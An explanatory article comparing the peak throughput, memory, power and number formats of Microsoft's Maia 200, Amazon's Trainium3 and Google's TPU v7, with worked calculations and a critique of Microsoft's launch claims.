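# How Microsoft's Maia 200 Compares with Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPU v7

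## What are these three chips, and what do their peak figures mean?

Maia 200 is a chip that Microsoft designed for running AI models in its data centres. Microsoft's announcement post of 26 January 2026, *Maia 200*, claims that the chip has three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's third-generation Trainium and higher FP8 performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU. (FP4 and FP8 are ways of storing a number in 4 or 8 bits.) These two claims compare peak specifications, the most arithmetic each chip could do in a second. The post also claims 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in Microsoft's own fleet.

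### The three chips

All three chips are accelerators, which specialise in the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Each comes from a company that rents out computing, rather than from Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the AI hardware market.

Maia 200 is the second generation of Microsoft's own accelerator, built for inference, the running of finished models. On the day Microsoft announced it, the chip was already running in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa. Outside developers could sign up for a preview of its programming tools, but it was unclear when customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could use servers containing the chip, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). In *Microsoft Maia 200 Beats Blackwell’s Efficiency*, XPU.pub expected Microsoft to keep the chip mostly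 for its own workloads and those of its partner OpenAI. That was roughly the case in October, when Maia 200 was serving Microsoft Copilot, OpenAI's models and Microsoft's in-house MAI models, according to McCallion's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (2026). GitHub Copilot and Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, were to follow by the end of 2026. A successor, Maia 300, goes into production in 2027.

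Trainium3 comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which made it generally available on 2 December 2025 (*Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*, 2025). Despite its name, the chip is for inference as well as training. Anyone with an AWS account is a potential user, and Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) pitches it to "organizations of all sizes". Customers rent the chips in machines called UltraServers, which hold up to 144 chips each.

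Google's TPU v7 is the seventh generation of its tensor processing unit (TPU). The generation's public name is Ironwood, and the version that Google Cloud rents out is called TPU7x. Google first showed the chip in April 2025, and Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series* dates its general availability to November of that year. It is the first TPU that Google designed mainly for large-scale inference, according to TechRadar's *Google's most powerful supercomputer ever has a combined memory of 1.77PB*, but Google Cloud's documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, gives training and inference equal weight. It is also the first TPU that Google sells to other companies for running their own inference, according to *TPUv7 Ironwood*, a glossary entry by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

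### What the chips do during inference

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers it computes with. Inference uses those weights to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. It processes every request in two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. The prompt includes the operator's standing instructions as well as the user's question, and can run to tens of thousands of tokens, according to Microsoft's technical paper *Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026). Because all of these tokens are available from the start, the chip can work on them in parallel, which gives its arithmetic units plenty of work.

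In the next phase, decode, the chip generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the entire text at every step, the chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache and reads them back each time. Users notice the speed of both phases. Xu and colleagues give typical targets of 300 to 4,000 milliseconds for the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each one after it, or 33 to 50 tokens per second for each user.

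A chip decoding for a single user would fetch the weights from memory for every token and use each one only once per fetch. Operators therefore serve many requests together, so that the chip can apply each weight it fetches to all of them. The number of requests a chip handles at once is the batch size. The saving is limited because each request has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chip must read separately. Response-time targets also limit the batch size, because a larger batch can slow down each user's tokens even as it raises total output.

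### Number formats

BF16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 GB in BF16, 100 GB in FP8 and 50 GB in FP4. Shorter formats are less precise, but their multipliers are smaller, so a designer can fit more of them on the same area of silicon.

The speed gained from a shorter number format depends on the chip, so a peak figure means little without its format. On Maia 200, FP4 arithmetic runs at twice the rate of FP8 and eight times that of BF16, according to *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), a post by two of the Microsoft executives responsible for the chip. Trainium3 runs FP4 at the same rate as FP8. Ironwood's FP8 rate is twice its BF16 rate, and Google Cloud lists no FP4 rate for it.

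### How to derive a peak figure

Peak throughput is a product of three numbers:

peak throughput = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

A cycle is one tick of the chip's clock. Matrix multiplication repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two operations by convention.

A chip's peak figure can be calculated from its design without running a model. For example, a hypothetical chip might have 1,000 arithmetic units, each able to do one 16-bit multiply-add per cycle, and a clock speed of 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the 16-bit peak is 1,000 × 2 × 1 billion, which is 2 trillion operations per second, or 2 TFLOPS. If each unit can do two multiply-adds per cycle on 8-bit numbers, the 8-bit peak is 4 TFLOPS. Raising the clock speed by 10% would increase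 the 8-bit peak to 4.4 TFLOPS.

The same calculation gives Trainium3's published peak for 8-bit and 4-bit formats. According to AWS's programming manual, *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, the chip has eight cores, each with a grid of 128 by 128 processing elements running at 2.4 GHz. In these formats, each element does four multiply-adds per cycle. The peak is therefore 8 × 128 × 128 × 4 × 2 × 2.4 billion, or 2,517 TFLOPS, which matches the specifications in AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. For BF16, the calculation without the factor of four gives 629 TFLOPS, but the specifications list 671, about 7% more than a 2.4 GHz clock allows.

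The paper by Xu and colleagues does not state Maia 200's clock rate, so it has to be inferred from the advertised peak. The chip's smallest building block is the tile, which can do 65,536 FP4 multiply-adds per cycle. Xu and colleagues describe four clusters of nine or ten tiles each. (The number may vary because some tiles are spares. Dighe and Levin mention that the design has redundant tiles so that a chip with a manufacturing flaw can still be used.) With nine tiles per cluster, the chip has 36 tiles. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that gives 36 × 65,536 × 2, or about 4.7 million operations per cycle. The chip would then need a clock rate of 2.15 GHz to reach Microsoft's advertised 10,145 TFLOPS.

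This matters when it comes to reading test results, because Microsoft's engineers ran their matrix tests at 2 GHz. At that speed the FP4 peak of the same 36 tiles is 9,437 TFLOPS, 7% below the advertised one, and the peaks for the other formats fall in proportion. A result of "99% of peak" in those tests is 99% of the lower number. (Readers who check the paper will find that its printed sum for the BF16 peak starts from the FP4 rate per tile. The result it gives, 1,180 TFLOPS, is nevertheless the right one for BF16 at 2 GHz.)

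Peak figures can also mislead when one is sparse and another is dense. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, which add nothing to a total, when enough of a model's weights are zero and the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. A sparse figure is the peak speed with this skipping, and a dense figure is the peak speed without it. For Trainium3 in BF16, AWS lists 671 TFLOPS dense and 2,517 sparse. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure would show a large lead that disappears on any model without the required zeros.

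### Memory, power and links

Most of the numbers the arithmetic units use are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. HBM holds the model's weights and the KV caches. Maia 200 has six stacks totaling 216 GB. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read from HBM. Maia 200's is 7 TB per second, so reading the full 216 GB once would take about 31 milliseconds.

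The processor also contains SRAM, a much smaller and faster memory than HBM. Maia 200 has 272 MB of it, roughly an eight-hundredth of its HBM capacity, but the chip can read it at 80 TB per second, according to Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026), a sponsored sheet. Signal65 compares SRAM to the tools on a builder's belt, HBM to the tools in the truck, and memory on other chips to a trip to the hardware store. Trainium3 has a similar amount of SRAM, 256 MiB. On both chips, programmers can control what goes into SRAM, so the benefit depends a good deal on how well they write the software.

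Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained power, in watts, that a chip's cooling must handle. It affects both the electricity bill and the number of chips that fit in a rack. Microsoft gives 750 W for Maia 200. Google has not published a figure for Ironwood, and outside estimates differ. XPU.pub estimates about 1 kW per chip, based on Google's statement that 9,216 liquid-cooled chips need nearly 10 megawatts, whereas Lynskey lists about 600 W. Any comparison of performance per watt with Ironwood is therefore uncertain.

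Large models do not fit on one chip, or would run too slowly there, so operators spread a model over several. The scale-up network is the set of fast links that lets those chips work together. Four Maia chips on a tray connect to each other directly, and Ethernet switches extend the network to up to 6,144 chips. Ironwood chips connect to their nearest neighbours in three dimensions, in groups of up to 9,216. Makers can quote link speed for one direction or for both combined. Maia 200's 2.8 TB per second is the combined figure, equal to 1.4 TB per second each way.

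### Why the peak is an upper limit

The formula for peak throughput leaves out memory, links and software. It assumes that every arithmetic unit has its next pair of numbers ready at every clock cycle. Some workloads come close to this. Xu and colleagues timed 6,143 matrix multiplications of sizes that matter for inference, and the best of the large ones reached 99.69% of peak in BF16 and 96% in FP8. Software can therefore keep the arithmetic units busy if the task is big enough.

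Memory speed limited the smaller multiplications instead, because the units finished their work before the memory could deliver more data. In these cases the chip achieved at most 51.4% of its peak memory bandwidth in the BF16 tests and 56% in the FP8 tests.

Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, also falls well short of the chip's peak. It mixes matrix multiplication with other kinds of calculation, and its effective peak on Maia 200 was 1,650 TFLOPS in results Microsoft showed at a chip conference in August, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). ServeTheHome does not give the number format, but the result is higher than the chip's BF16 peak, so at least part of the work must have used shorter numbers. The result is about a third of the FP8 peak of 5,072 TFLOPS.

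All of these are tests of single operations under good conditions. A model in service runs thousands of operations of different sizes and passes data between chips. Dighe and Levin wrote on the day of the announcement that data movement limits inference more often than peak arithmetic does. The clearest example is decoding with a small batch, where the chip does so little arithmetic with each weight it fetches that most of its multipliers sit idle. A chip with better memory, links or software can therefore generate text faster than one with a higher peak.

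## How did Microsoft make the comparisons?

Microsoft compared its own peak specifications for Maia 200 with those that Amazon and Google had already published for their chips. Neither of the technical posts from launch day describes a test in which the chips ran the same model.

### The two launch posts

Scott Guthrie, the executive responsible for Microsoft's cloud services, wrote the announcement post and presents the FP4 and FP8 claims in it as comparisons of "performance". His evidence is a table titled "Industry-leading capability", with its contents described in the caption as "peak specifications". He concludes that Maia 200 is "the most performant, first-party silicon from any hyperscaler", meaning the fastest chip that any of the largest cloud companies has designed for itself.

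The architecture post that Dighe and Levin published the same day describes the design in much more detail, but it contains no test results either. They write of "industry leading tokens per dollar and per watt" but don't give a number of tokens. One number would not be enough by their own account of inference, which describes performance as a curve, the "efficient frontier", relating what a system can do to its cost, response time and energy use. An interactive assistant has to answer quickly, while a company summarising documents in bulk mostly wants cheap tokens. A peak specification can't be placed on that curve because it isn't measured by generating tokens for users.

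To put Maia 200 on the curve, Microsoft would have had to state at least the following:

- The model. Its size determines how much data the chip must fetch for each token, and some models tolerate 4-bit numbers better than others.
- The workload, especially the lengths of the prompts and answers. Long prompts with short answers reward fast arithmetic, and short prompts with long answers reward memory bandwidth.
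- The batch size. A chip can look fast with hundreds of simultaneous requests and slow with four.
- The latency target, for the first token and for each one after it.
- The test setup: how many chips, how they connect, their clock speed and the version of the software.

The launch posts give none of these for any of the three chips.

When a comparison reports results at only one latency target, the choice of target can determine which chip wins. SemiAnalysis, for example, benchmarked Google's TPU v7 against two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and B300. At a speed of 20 tokens per second for each user, the TPU processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, about 5% more than either GPU. At most speeds, however, the TPU did not beat the GPUs.

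Microsoft could have run a test like this, since both rival chips were available to rent by December 2025. It would have taken a lot of work, because each chip needs software tuned to its design. Amazon and Google could also reasonably have questioned whether Microsoft had tuned their chips as carefully as its own. Comparing published specifications avoids that dispute, but it doesn't show how the chips perform when they run a model.

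Microsoft had published no benchmarks, but some news coverage implied that it had. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026) reported that Maia 200 had three times Trainium's performance "on certain popular AI benchmarks" and beat Google's chip on others. These "benchmarks" appear to be the FP4 and FP8 rows of the table. Holger Mueller, a Constellation Research analyst quoted in the same article, correctly read the figures as specifications and thought customer adoption would matter more.

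### The table and where its numbers come from

heise online's *Microsoft Azure* reproduced Microsoft's table and added a column for Maia 100, the previous generation. The table below gives heise's figures for the three current chips beside the ones that Amazon and Google publish themselves. Scale-up bandwidth is for one direction, so Amazon's and Google's totals appear here at half their published size.

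| | Maia 200 | Trainium3, Microsoft's table | Trainium3, AWS | TPU v7, Microsoft's table | TPU v7, Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (TFLOPS) | 1,268 | 671 | 671 | 2,307 | 2,307 |
| FP8 (TFLOPS) | 5,072 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 4,614 | 4,614 |
| FP4 (TFLOPS) | 10,145 | 2,517 | 2,517 | none | none |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 144 GB | 144 GiB | 192 GB | 192 GiB |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 7.38 |
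| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.28 or 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The arithmetic rows match exactly, so Microsoft did not understate its rivals' peak throughput. Microsoft could fill in the table without access to their chips. AWS had announced Trainium3's FP8 throughput, memory capacity and memory bandwidth eight weeks earlier.

The remaining differences are small. AWS and Google Cloud give memory capacity in GiB, a binary unit about 7% larger than a GB, but the difference is probably only in the labels. Memory makers build their chips in binary sizes and usually call the unit a GB. According to NAND Research's *Research Note*, Maia 200's 216 GB consists of six stacks of 36 GB each. Those are most likely binary gigabytes too. Google writes both "192 GiB" and "192 GB" on the same page. If the labels are taken literally, Google's 192 GiB is 206 GB, which would cut Maia 200's lead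 in capacity from 24 GB to 10 GB.

Scale-up bandwidth is the only row where Microsoft's number for a rival differs from the rival's own. Microsoft lists 1.2 TB per second each way for Trainium3. Amazon's chip specifications list 2.56 TB per second, or 1.28 each way if that figure combines both directions. Its UltraServer specifications list 2,048 GiB per second for each chip, which is about 2.2 TB, or 1.1 each way. Maia 200 has the fastest links of the three chips whichever figure is right.

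Microsoft's table also leaves out a difference in number formats. Amazon's 8-bit and 4-bit figures are for MXFP8 and MXFP4, in which a small block of numbers shares a scaling factor, but the table uses only the labels FP8 and FP4. The difference doesn't affect the count of operations per second, but two 4-bit formats can differ in how well they preserve a model's accuracy. Fast FP4 arithmetic is no use for a model whose answers become unacceptable in that chip's version of FP4.

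The full table is less favourable to Microsoft than the claims Guthrie drew from it. Guthrie compared Maia 200 with Amazon's chip in FP4 but with Google's in FP8, reasonably, because Google lists no FP4 figure. But TPU v7 is well ahead of Maia 200 in BF16 and slightly ahead in memory bandwidth, so "most performant" is true only of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

heise had a different complaint: that it was imprecise to compare a chip built for inference with Trainium3, which in heise's view is primarily for training. The objection is weak, because AWS promises "the best token economics" for reasoning and agentic applications, which are inference workloads.

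In February 2026, the research firm Signal65 repeated the comparison in a report marked as sponsored, *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (Shrout, 2026). The report reuses the specifications, labels all the throughput figures "dense", and fills the gap in the TPU's FP4 row with 4,614 TFLOPS, the chip's FP8 figure. This is a reasonable guess at how fast the TPU would run a 4-bit model, because a chip without FP4 arithmetic can store weights in 4 bits and convert them to 8 before multiplying. But the FP4 figure is not a Google specification, and Shrout's statement that Maia 200 has more than twice the TPU's FP4 peak depends on it.

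In the report, Shrout calls peak specifications "directional indicators" and lists what they don't show, including sustained throughput on popular models, efficiency across many chips and the total cost of a generated token. Signal65's companion infographic has the slogan "Performance Validation & Analysis", but it gives the same peak figures for the rival chips, so neither document is independent evidence that Maia 200 is faster.

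### Power and throughput per watt

Guthrie gives Maia 200's power as a 750 W "SoC TDP". (An SoC, or system on a chip, combines several functions on one piece of silicon.) Microsoft has kept to that number. A week after the launch, Whalen (2026), in *Join Microsoft as we share more on Maia 200*, put it at about 750 W, and ServeTheHome reported 750 W from Microsoft's conference talk in August.

heise's version of the table has 880 W instead, along with 700 W for Trainium3 and 1,000 W for TPU v7. The row's heading is "TDP (estimated)". heise credits the table's data to Microsoft but does not say who made the estimates, or how. It would be strange for Microsoft to estimate the power of its own chip, and stranger still to arrive at 130 W more than Guthrie's text gives.

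The two figures may cover different parts. If 750 W covers the processor alone, the other 130 W could go to the six HBM stacks, at about 22 W each. This is a guess, and ServeTheHome's description of 750 W as the "total chip TDP" is evidence against it. heise found it unclear whether the power figure included the memory and the chip's 28 Ethernet ports.

The row also mixes different kinds of power figure. For Maia 100, heise lists 500 W, but according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024), that is the limit Microsoft set for inference in production, and the chip's TDP is 700 W. NAND Research calls Maia 200's 750 W a 50% increase over its predecessor's advertised power, but TDP rose by only 7%.

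Amazon's specifications for Trainium3 include no power figure, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists its power as a question mark. An earlier remark from Amazon suggests that the chip draws more than 700 W. In 2024 Prasad Kalyanaraman, a vice president at AWS, said that Trainium3 would need liquid cooling and that chips drawing 1,000 W or more require it, according to Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip*. This does not establish that Trainium3 draws 1,000 W, because operators also use liquid to cool lower-power chips that sit close together, as Microsoft does with Maia 200 in some of its data centres. Amazon also ended up offering Trainium3 in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled racks, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025).

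The 1,000 W figure for TPU v7 agrees with XPU.pub's estimate. But that estimate is based on a Google statement, which appears in *Google Unveils Ironwood, Its Seventh-Generation Tensor Processing Unit for LLMs, Gen AI*, that covers both the chips and the network that links them. The estimate is therefore each chip's share of a larger system, and the chip's own TDP is probably lower. Lynskey estimated it at about 600 W. Comparing a system share for Google's chip with a processor figure for Microsoft's makes Maia 200 look better than it should.

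Dividing peak throughput by each of these power figures gives the following results, in TFLOPS per watt:

| Chip and assumed power | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 at 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Maia 200 at 880 W | 1.4 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| Trainium3 at 700 W | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Trainium3 at 1,000 W | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| TPU v7 at 600 W | 3.8 | 7.7 | none |
| TPU v7 at 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.6 | none |

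Maia 200 delivers more performance per watt than Trainium3 under any plausible assumption about their power draw. Even if Maia 200 draws 880 W, Trainium3 would have to draw less than about 440 W to match it in FP8, and even less in FP4.

Whether Maia 200 beats TPU v7 in FP8 performance per watt depends on the power figures used. Maia 200 leads by 47% if it draws 750 W and the TPU draws 1,000 W, but trails by 25% if it draws 880 W and the TPU draws 600 W. With Maia 200 at 750 W, the chips tie when the TPU draws about 680 W, which is well within the range of outside estimates. In BF16, the TPU leads with every combination of power figures.

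Even with reliable power figures, these ratios would be a poor guide to electricity costs, because a chip decoding text may run far below both its peak throughput and its TDP. A more useful measure for an operator would be the number of tokens a whole rack produces per unit of energy, including the energy used by host processors, switches and cooling.

### What Microsoft's modelling could show

Microsoft worked on performance before it had a chip to test. Guthrie describes a "pre-silicon environment", software that imitated the planned hardware and modelled how large language models would compute and communicate on it. Engineers used it from the earliest stages to design the chip, network and software together.

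A very simple model of this kind divides the amount of data a step must read by the memory bandwidth. If a language model has 100 GB of weights and the chip reads memory at 7 TB per second, a decoding step that uses all the weights takes at least 14 milliseconds. A designer can see from this that doubling the number of multipliers would not shorten the step, but doubling the memory bandwidth could halve it. A real simulator does the same kind of calculation in far more detail, tracking data as it moves between memories, arithmetic units and chips. That detail makes it useful for comparing design options and finding bottlenecks, and programmers can write and debug software on it while the factory is still making the chip.

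Guthrie's account suggests that the last of these uses went well. AI models were running on Maia 200 within days of the first packaged chip's arrival. Getting from the first chip to the first rack in a data centre took less than half as long as in "comparable AI infrastructure programs", which Guthrie does not name. This quick progress is evidence that software written for the simulated chip worked on the real one. It is much weaker evidence about speed, because a program can run correctly and still leave most of the hardware idle.

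A simulator's speed predictions depend on what its builders assume about clock rates, memory efficiency, network congestion and software quality. Comparing the predictions with timings from the finished chip would show how good those assumptions were, but Microsoft published neither the predictions nor the timings at launch. Its developer kit includes a simulator and a cost calculator, which give outside developers in the preview predicted results, not measured ones, for their own models.

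The modelling is even less useful for the comparisons with Amazon and Google. Microsoft knows Maia 200's full design but has only public information about how Trainium3 and TPU v7 schedule work and move data. Simulating either chip would therefore take many more guesses than simulating Maia 200, and Guthrie does not mention any such simulation.

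## Is Maia 200 three or four times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4?

Maia 200's peak FP4 throughput is four times Trainium3's, according to Microsoft's table (10,145 versus 2,517 TFLOPS, a ratio of 4.03), but Guthrie wrote "three times" in the same post. *Microsoft Takes On AWS, Google And Nvidia With Maia 200 AI Chip*, in the trade magazine CRN, reported a fourfold lead and seems to have relied on the table.

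Neither of Microsoft's launch posts explains the lower number. The simplest guess is a slip in wording. 10,145 is 303% more than 2,517, or "three times more", and an editor could easily have shortened that to "three times". Microsoft may also have been cautious because a chip can't always hold its top clock speed under a heavy load, but the clock would have to drop to about 1.6 GHz to bring the ratio down to three. At 2 GHz, the speed at which Microsoft's engineers ran their matrix tests, Maia 200's FP4 peak is still 3.75 times Trainium3's. Microsoft is less likely to have divided by some other Trainium3 figure, because that figure would have to be about 3,380 TFLOPS and AWS lists nothing close to it.

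PYMNTS's *Microsoft Ramps Up AI Chip Race With Google and Amazon* attributes the threefold claim to "certain internal benchmarks". PYMNTS probably misread the table the same way SiliconANGLE did.

### Where the fourfold lead comes from

Maia 200 is twice as fast as Trainium3 in FP8. It is four times as fast in FP4 because it runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, while Trainium3 runs both at the same rate.

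Maia 200's peak FP8 throughput is 5,072 TFLOPS, 2.02 times Trainium3's 2,517. If Maia 200 has 36 active tiles, it can do about 1.18 million FP8 multiply-adds per cycle, 2.25 times Trainium3's 524,288. Its clock is about 10% slower (2.15 GHz against 2.4 GHz), which reduces the ratio to 2.02.

In BF16, Maia 200's 1,268 TFLOPS is 1.89 times Trainium3's 671. With the 629 TFLOPS that Trainium3's 2.4 GHz clock allows, the ratio would again be 2.02.

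AWS's programming manual confirms that each Trainium3 core has the same peak, 315 TFLOPS, in MXFP8 and MXFP4. This is because of how a core multiplies matrices. It holds part of one matrix in its grid of processing elements and streams the other matrix through the grid. In BF16, each element holds one number and multiplies it by one incoming number per cycle. In MXFP8, each element holds four numbers, and each cycle it multiplies each by a different incoming number and adds up the four products.

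In MXFP4, each element still multiplies four pairs of numbers per cycle. Four FP4 numbers take up only 16 of the 32 bits that four FP8 numbers fill, so half the space goes unused. To double the FP4 rate, Amazon would have had to build elements that multiply eight pairs per cycle.

AWS doesn't say why it chose not to, but Nvidia's B200 also runs two formats at the same rate. Its 6-bit and 8-bit numbers run at the same speed because they share circuits, according to SemiAnalysis. On AMD's MI355X, 6-bit numbers run faster because they share the 4-bit circuits instead. Sharing circuits saves silicon, and Amazon may have made a similar choice for Trainium3.

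AWS lists only one sparse peak for Trainium3, 2,517 TFLOPS for 16-bit formats, which is almost twice Maia 200's dense BF16 peak. Tom's Hardware lists the patterns of zeros that Trainium3 supports, such as 1:4, in which at most one number in every group of four may be non-zero. To run four times as fast, the chip would have to skip three of every four multiplications, so most of the model's weights would have to be zero.

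### What Trainium3 gains from FP4

Trainium3 still benefits from storing weights in FP4, which roughly halves the memory they take up and the weight data the chip must read at each decoding step.

For example, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). In MXFP8 the weights would fill about 1,130 GB, which takes eight Trainium3 chips with 144 GB each. In MXFP4 they would fill about 580 GB and fit on five chips, though an operator would also need memory for the KV caches.

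Trainium3 probably gains less from storing activations in FP4 than from storing weights in FP4. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes, so the chip has to convert them as the model runs, whereas an operator can convert the weights once, in advance. Trainium3 has an instruction that converts 16-bit numbers to MXFP8, but AWS's programming manual describes no equivalent for MXFP4. FP4 weights with FP8 activations would therefore suit the chip better than FP4 for both.

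### What a 4-bit number can hold

Four bits have only 16 possible patterns. The usual FP4 layout, called E2M1, uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa, which adds a half step between powers of two. It can represent these numbers and their negatives:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

The gaps between FP4 values widen as the numbers grow. FP4 has no value between 4 and 6, so 4.9 rounds to 4 and 5.1 rounds to 6. FP8, with 256 bit patterns, has much smaller gaps and a much wider range.

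A model's weights are often far smaller than 0.5, and rounding them directly to FP4 would turn most of them into zero. To avoid this, software uses block scaling. It splits the numbers into short blocks, divides each block by a scale factor that makes good use of FP4's range, which goes up to 6, and rounds the results to FP4. It stores the scale factor with the block, and the hardware multiplies it back in later.

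MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use E2M1 numbers but scale them differently:

- **MXFP4** is an open standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. Each block has 32 numbers and an 8-bit scale factor, which must be a power of two. The scale factor adds a quarter of a bit per number, for a total of 4.25 bits.
- **NVFP4** is Nvidia's format. Each block has 16 numbers, and the scale factor is an FP8 number, which can fall between powers of two. A further scale factor covers the whole matrix. The total is about 4.5 bits per number.

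Here is how the two formats store a row of six numbers. The largest is 1.30. MXFP4 takes the largest power of two that does not exceed it, which is 1, and divides that by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. The scale factor is therefore 0.25. NVFP4 can choose a scale factor that brings 1.30 close to 6. The ideal would be 1.30 ÷ 6, or about 0.217, and the nearest FP8 value is 0.21875. (This leaves out the scale factor for the whole matrix.)

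| Step | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.11 | −0.42 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| MXFP4: divided by 0.25 | 0.44 | −1.68 | 3.72 | 0.20 | 2.44 | 5.20 |
| MXFP4: rounded to FP4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| MXFP4: multiplied back | 0.125 | −0.375 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| NVFP4: divided by 0.21875 | 0.50 | −1.92 | 4.25 | 0.23 | 2.79 | 5.94 |
| NVFP4: rounded to FP4 | 0.5 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
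| NVFP4: multiplied back | 0.109 | −0.438 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.656 | 1.313 |

The average error is 0.08 in MXFP4 and 0.03 in NVFP4, but this row happens to suit NVFP4. If its largest number were 1.5, both formats would use a scale factor of 0.25 and give identical results. If it were 1.9, MXFP4 would divide it by 0.25 to get 7.6. That is above the FP4 maximum of 6, so MXFP4 would have to store it as 6, which converts back to 1.5.

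In either format, one unusually large number can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the 1.30 in the example were 12, both scale factors would be 2. The numbers 0.11, −0.42 and 0.05 would all become zero, and 0.93 and 0.61 would both become 1. NVFP4's blocks are half as long, so a large number affects 15 neighbours instead of 31.

It is unclear whether the two FP4 figures in Microsoft's table refer to the same format. Trainium3 uses MXFP4, but Microsoft's launch posts don't describe how Maia 200 scales blocks of FP4 values. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* reports that the chip abandons "proprietary MX data formats" to be compatible with other software. MXFP4 is not proprietary, so Maia 200 could still use it.

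### How much accuracy FP4 costs

Rounding errors like those above are called quantization errors. They can build up from one layer of a model to the next, as Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains for training.

Dighe and Levin write that industry results "consistently show" that formats such as FP4 can keep a model accurate during inference, but they name no model, test or score. Convincing evidence would include the same model's scores in 16, 8 and 4 bits on the same questions. The questions would include long reasoning problems, where an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. The published results would also include whether the activations were in FP4 or only the weights, because the full FP4 peak applies only when both are.

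In *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (2026), Ron Diamant, the chief architect of Trainium, acknowledges that low-precision formats usually reduce quality. His post promotes a new way of storing 4-bit numbers on Amazon's next chip. According to *AWS présente Trainium4* (2026), Le Fil IA's AI-written summary of the post, today's 4-bit formats provide only about three effective bits.

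In information theory, each extra bit can halve the typical rounding error. If Amazon measures effective bits this way, a format with three effective bits has about twice the rounding error of the best possible 4-bit format. This would also apply to Trainium3's own MXFP4.

Amazon has an interest in making current formats look wasteful. Effective bits also measure how accurately a format stores numbers, not how well a model answers questions. Some models may lose almost nothing when their rounding errors double, and others may become unusable for hard tasks. An operator would have to test each model before relying on Maia 200's FP4 speed.

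### FP8 activations with FP4 weights

Dighe and Levin say that Maia 200 can also multiply FP8 activations by FP4 weights, "to maximize throughput without compromising accuracy". This is an attractive compromise because activations tend to contain the unusually large numbers that make an FP4 block inaccurate.

They give no speed for this mode. The answer matters a great deal for the comparison with Trainium3:

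- If the mode runs at the FP8 rate, the peak is 5,072 TFLOPS and Maia 200's lead is 2.02.
- If it runs at the full FP4 rate, the peak is 10,145 TFLOPS and the lead is 4.03.

Their post describes a "reshaper" that converts low-precision numbers to a longer format before the calculation, which points to the lower rate. If the reshaper turns the FP4 weights into FP8, the chip is doing FP8 arithmetic, and the shorter weights save only memory and data movement. Trainium3 gets the same kind of saving.

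The higher rate is physically possible, though. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the product of the number of significant bits in its two inputs. The common form of FP8 has four significant bits and FP4 has two, counting the leading bit that neither format stores. An FP8-by-FP4 multiplier therefore needs about half the circuitry of an FP8-by-FP8 one, so a designer could fit twice as many. But the chip would then have to deliver FP8 activations twice as fast.

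Many models will mix formats anyway, with sensitive layers in FP8 and the rest in FP4. If *x* is the share of the arithmetic that runs in FP4 and the rest runs in FP8, Maia 200's lead in peak throughput is:

lead = 4.03 ÷ (2 − *x*)

If all the work is in FP4, *x* is 1 and Maia 200 is 4.03 times as fast as Trainium3. If half is in FP4, Maia 200 is 2.7 times as fast. If two-thirds is in FP4, it is almost exactly three times as fast, which would fit Guthrie's claim, but nothing in either launch post suggests that he calculated his figure this way.

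Any BF16 work lowers the lead further. If 60% of the arithmetic is in FP4, 30% in FP8 and 10% in BF16, Maia 200 is about 2.6 times as fast as Trainium3. A BF16 operation takes Maia 200 eight times as long as an FP4 operation, so the BF16 work takes up 40% of the chip's total time.

### Is Trainium3 mainly a training chip?

Amazon's marketing mentions both training and inference, but that can't fully settle heise online's objection that Trainium3 is primarily for training. The chip's design and how customers use it are better evidence.

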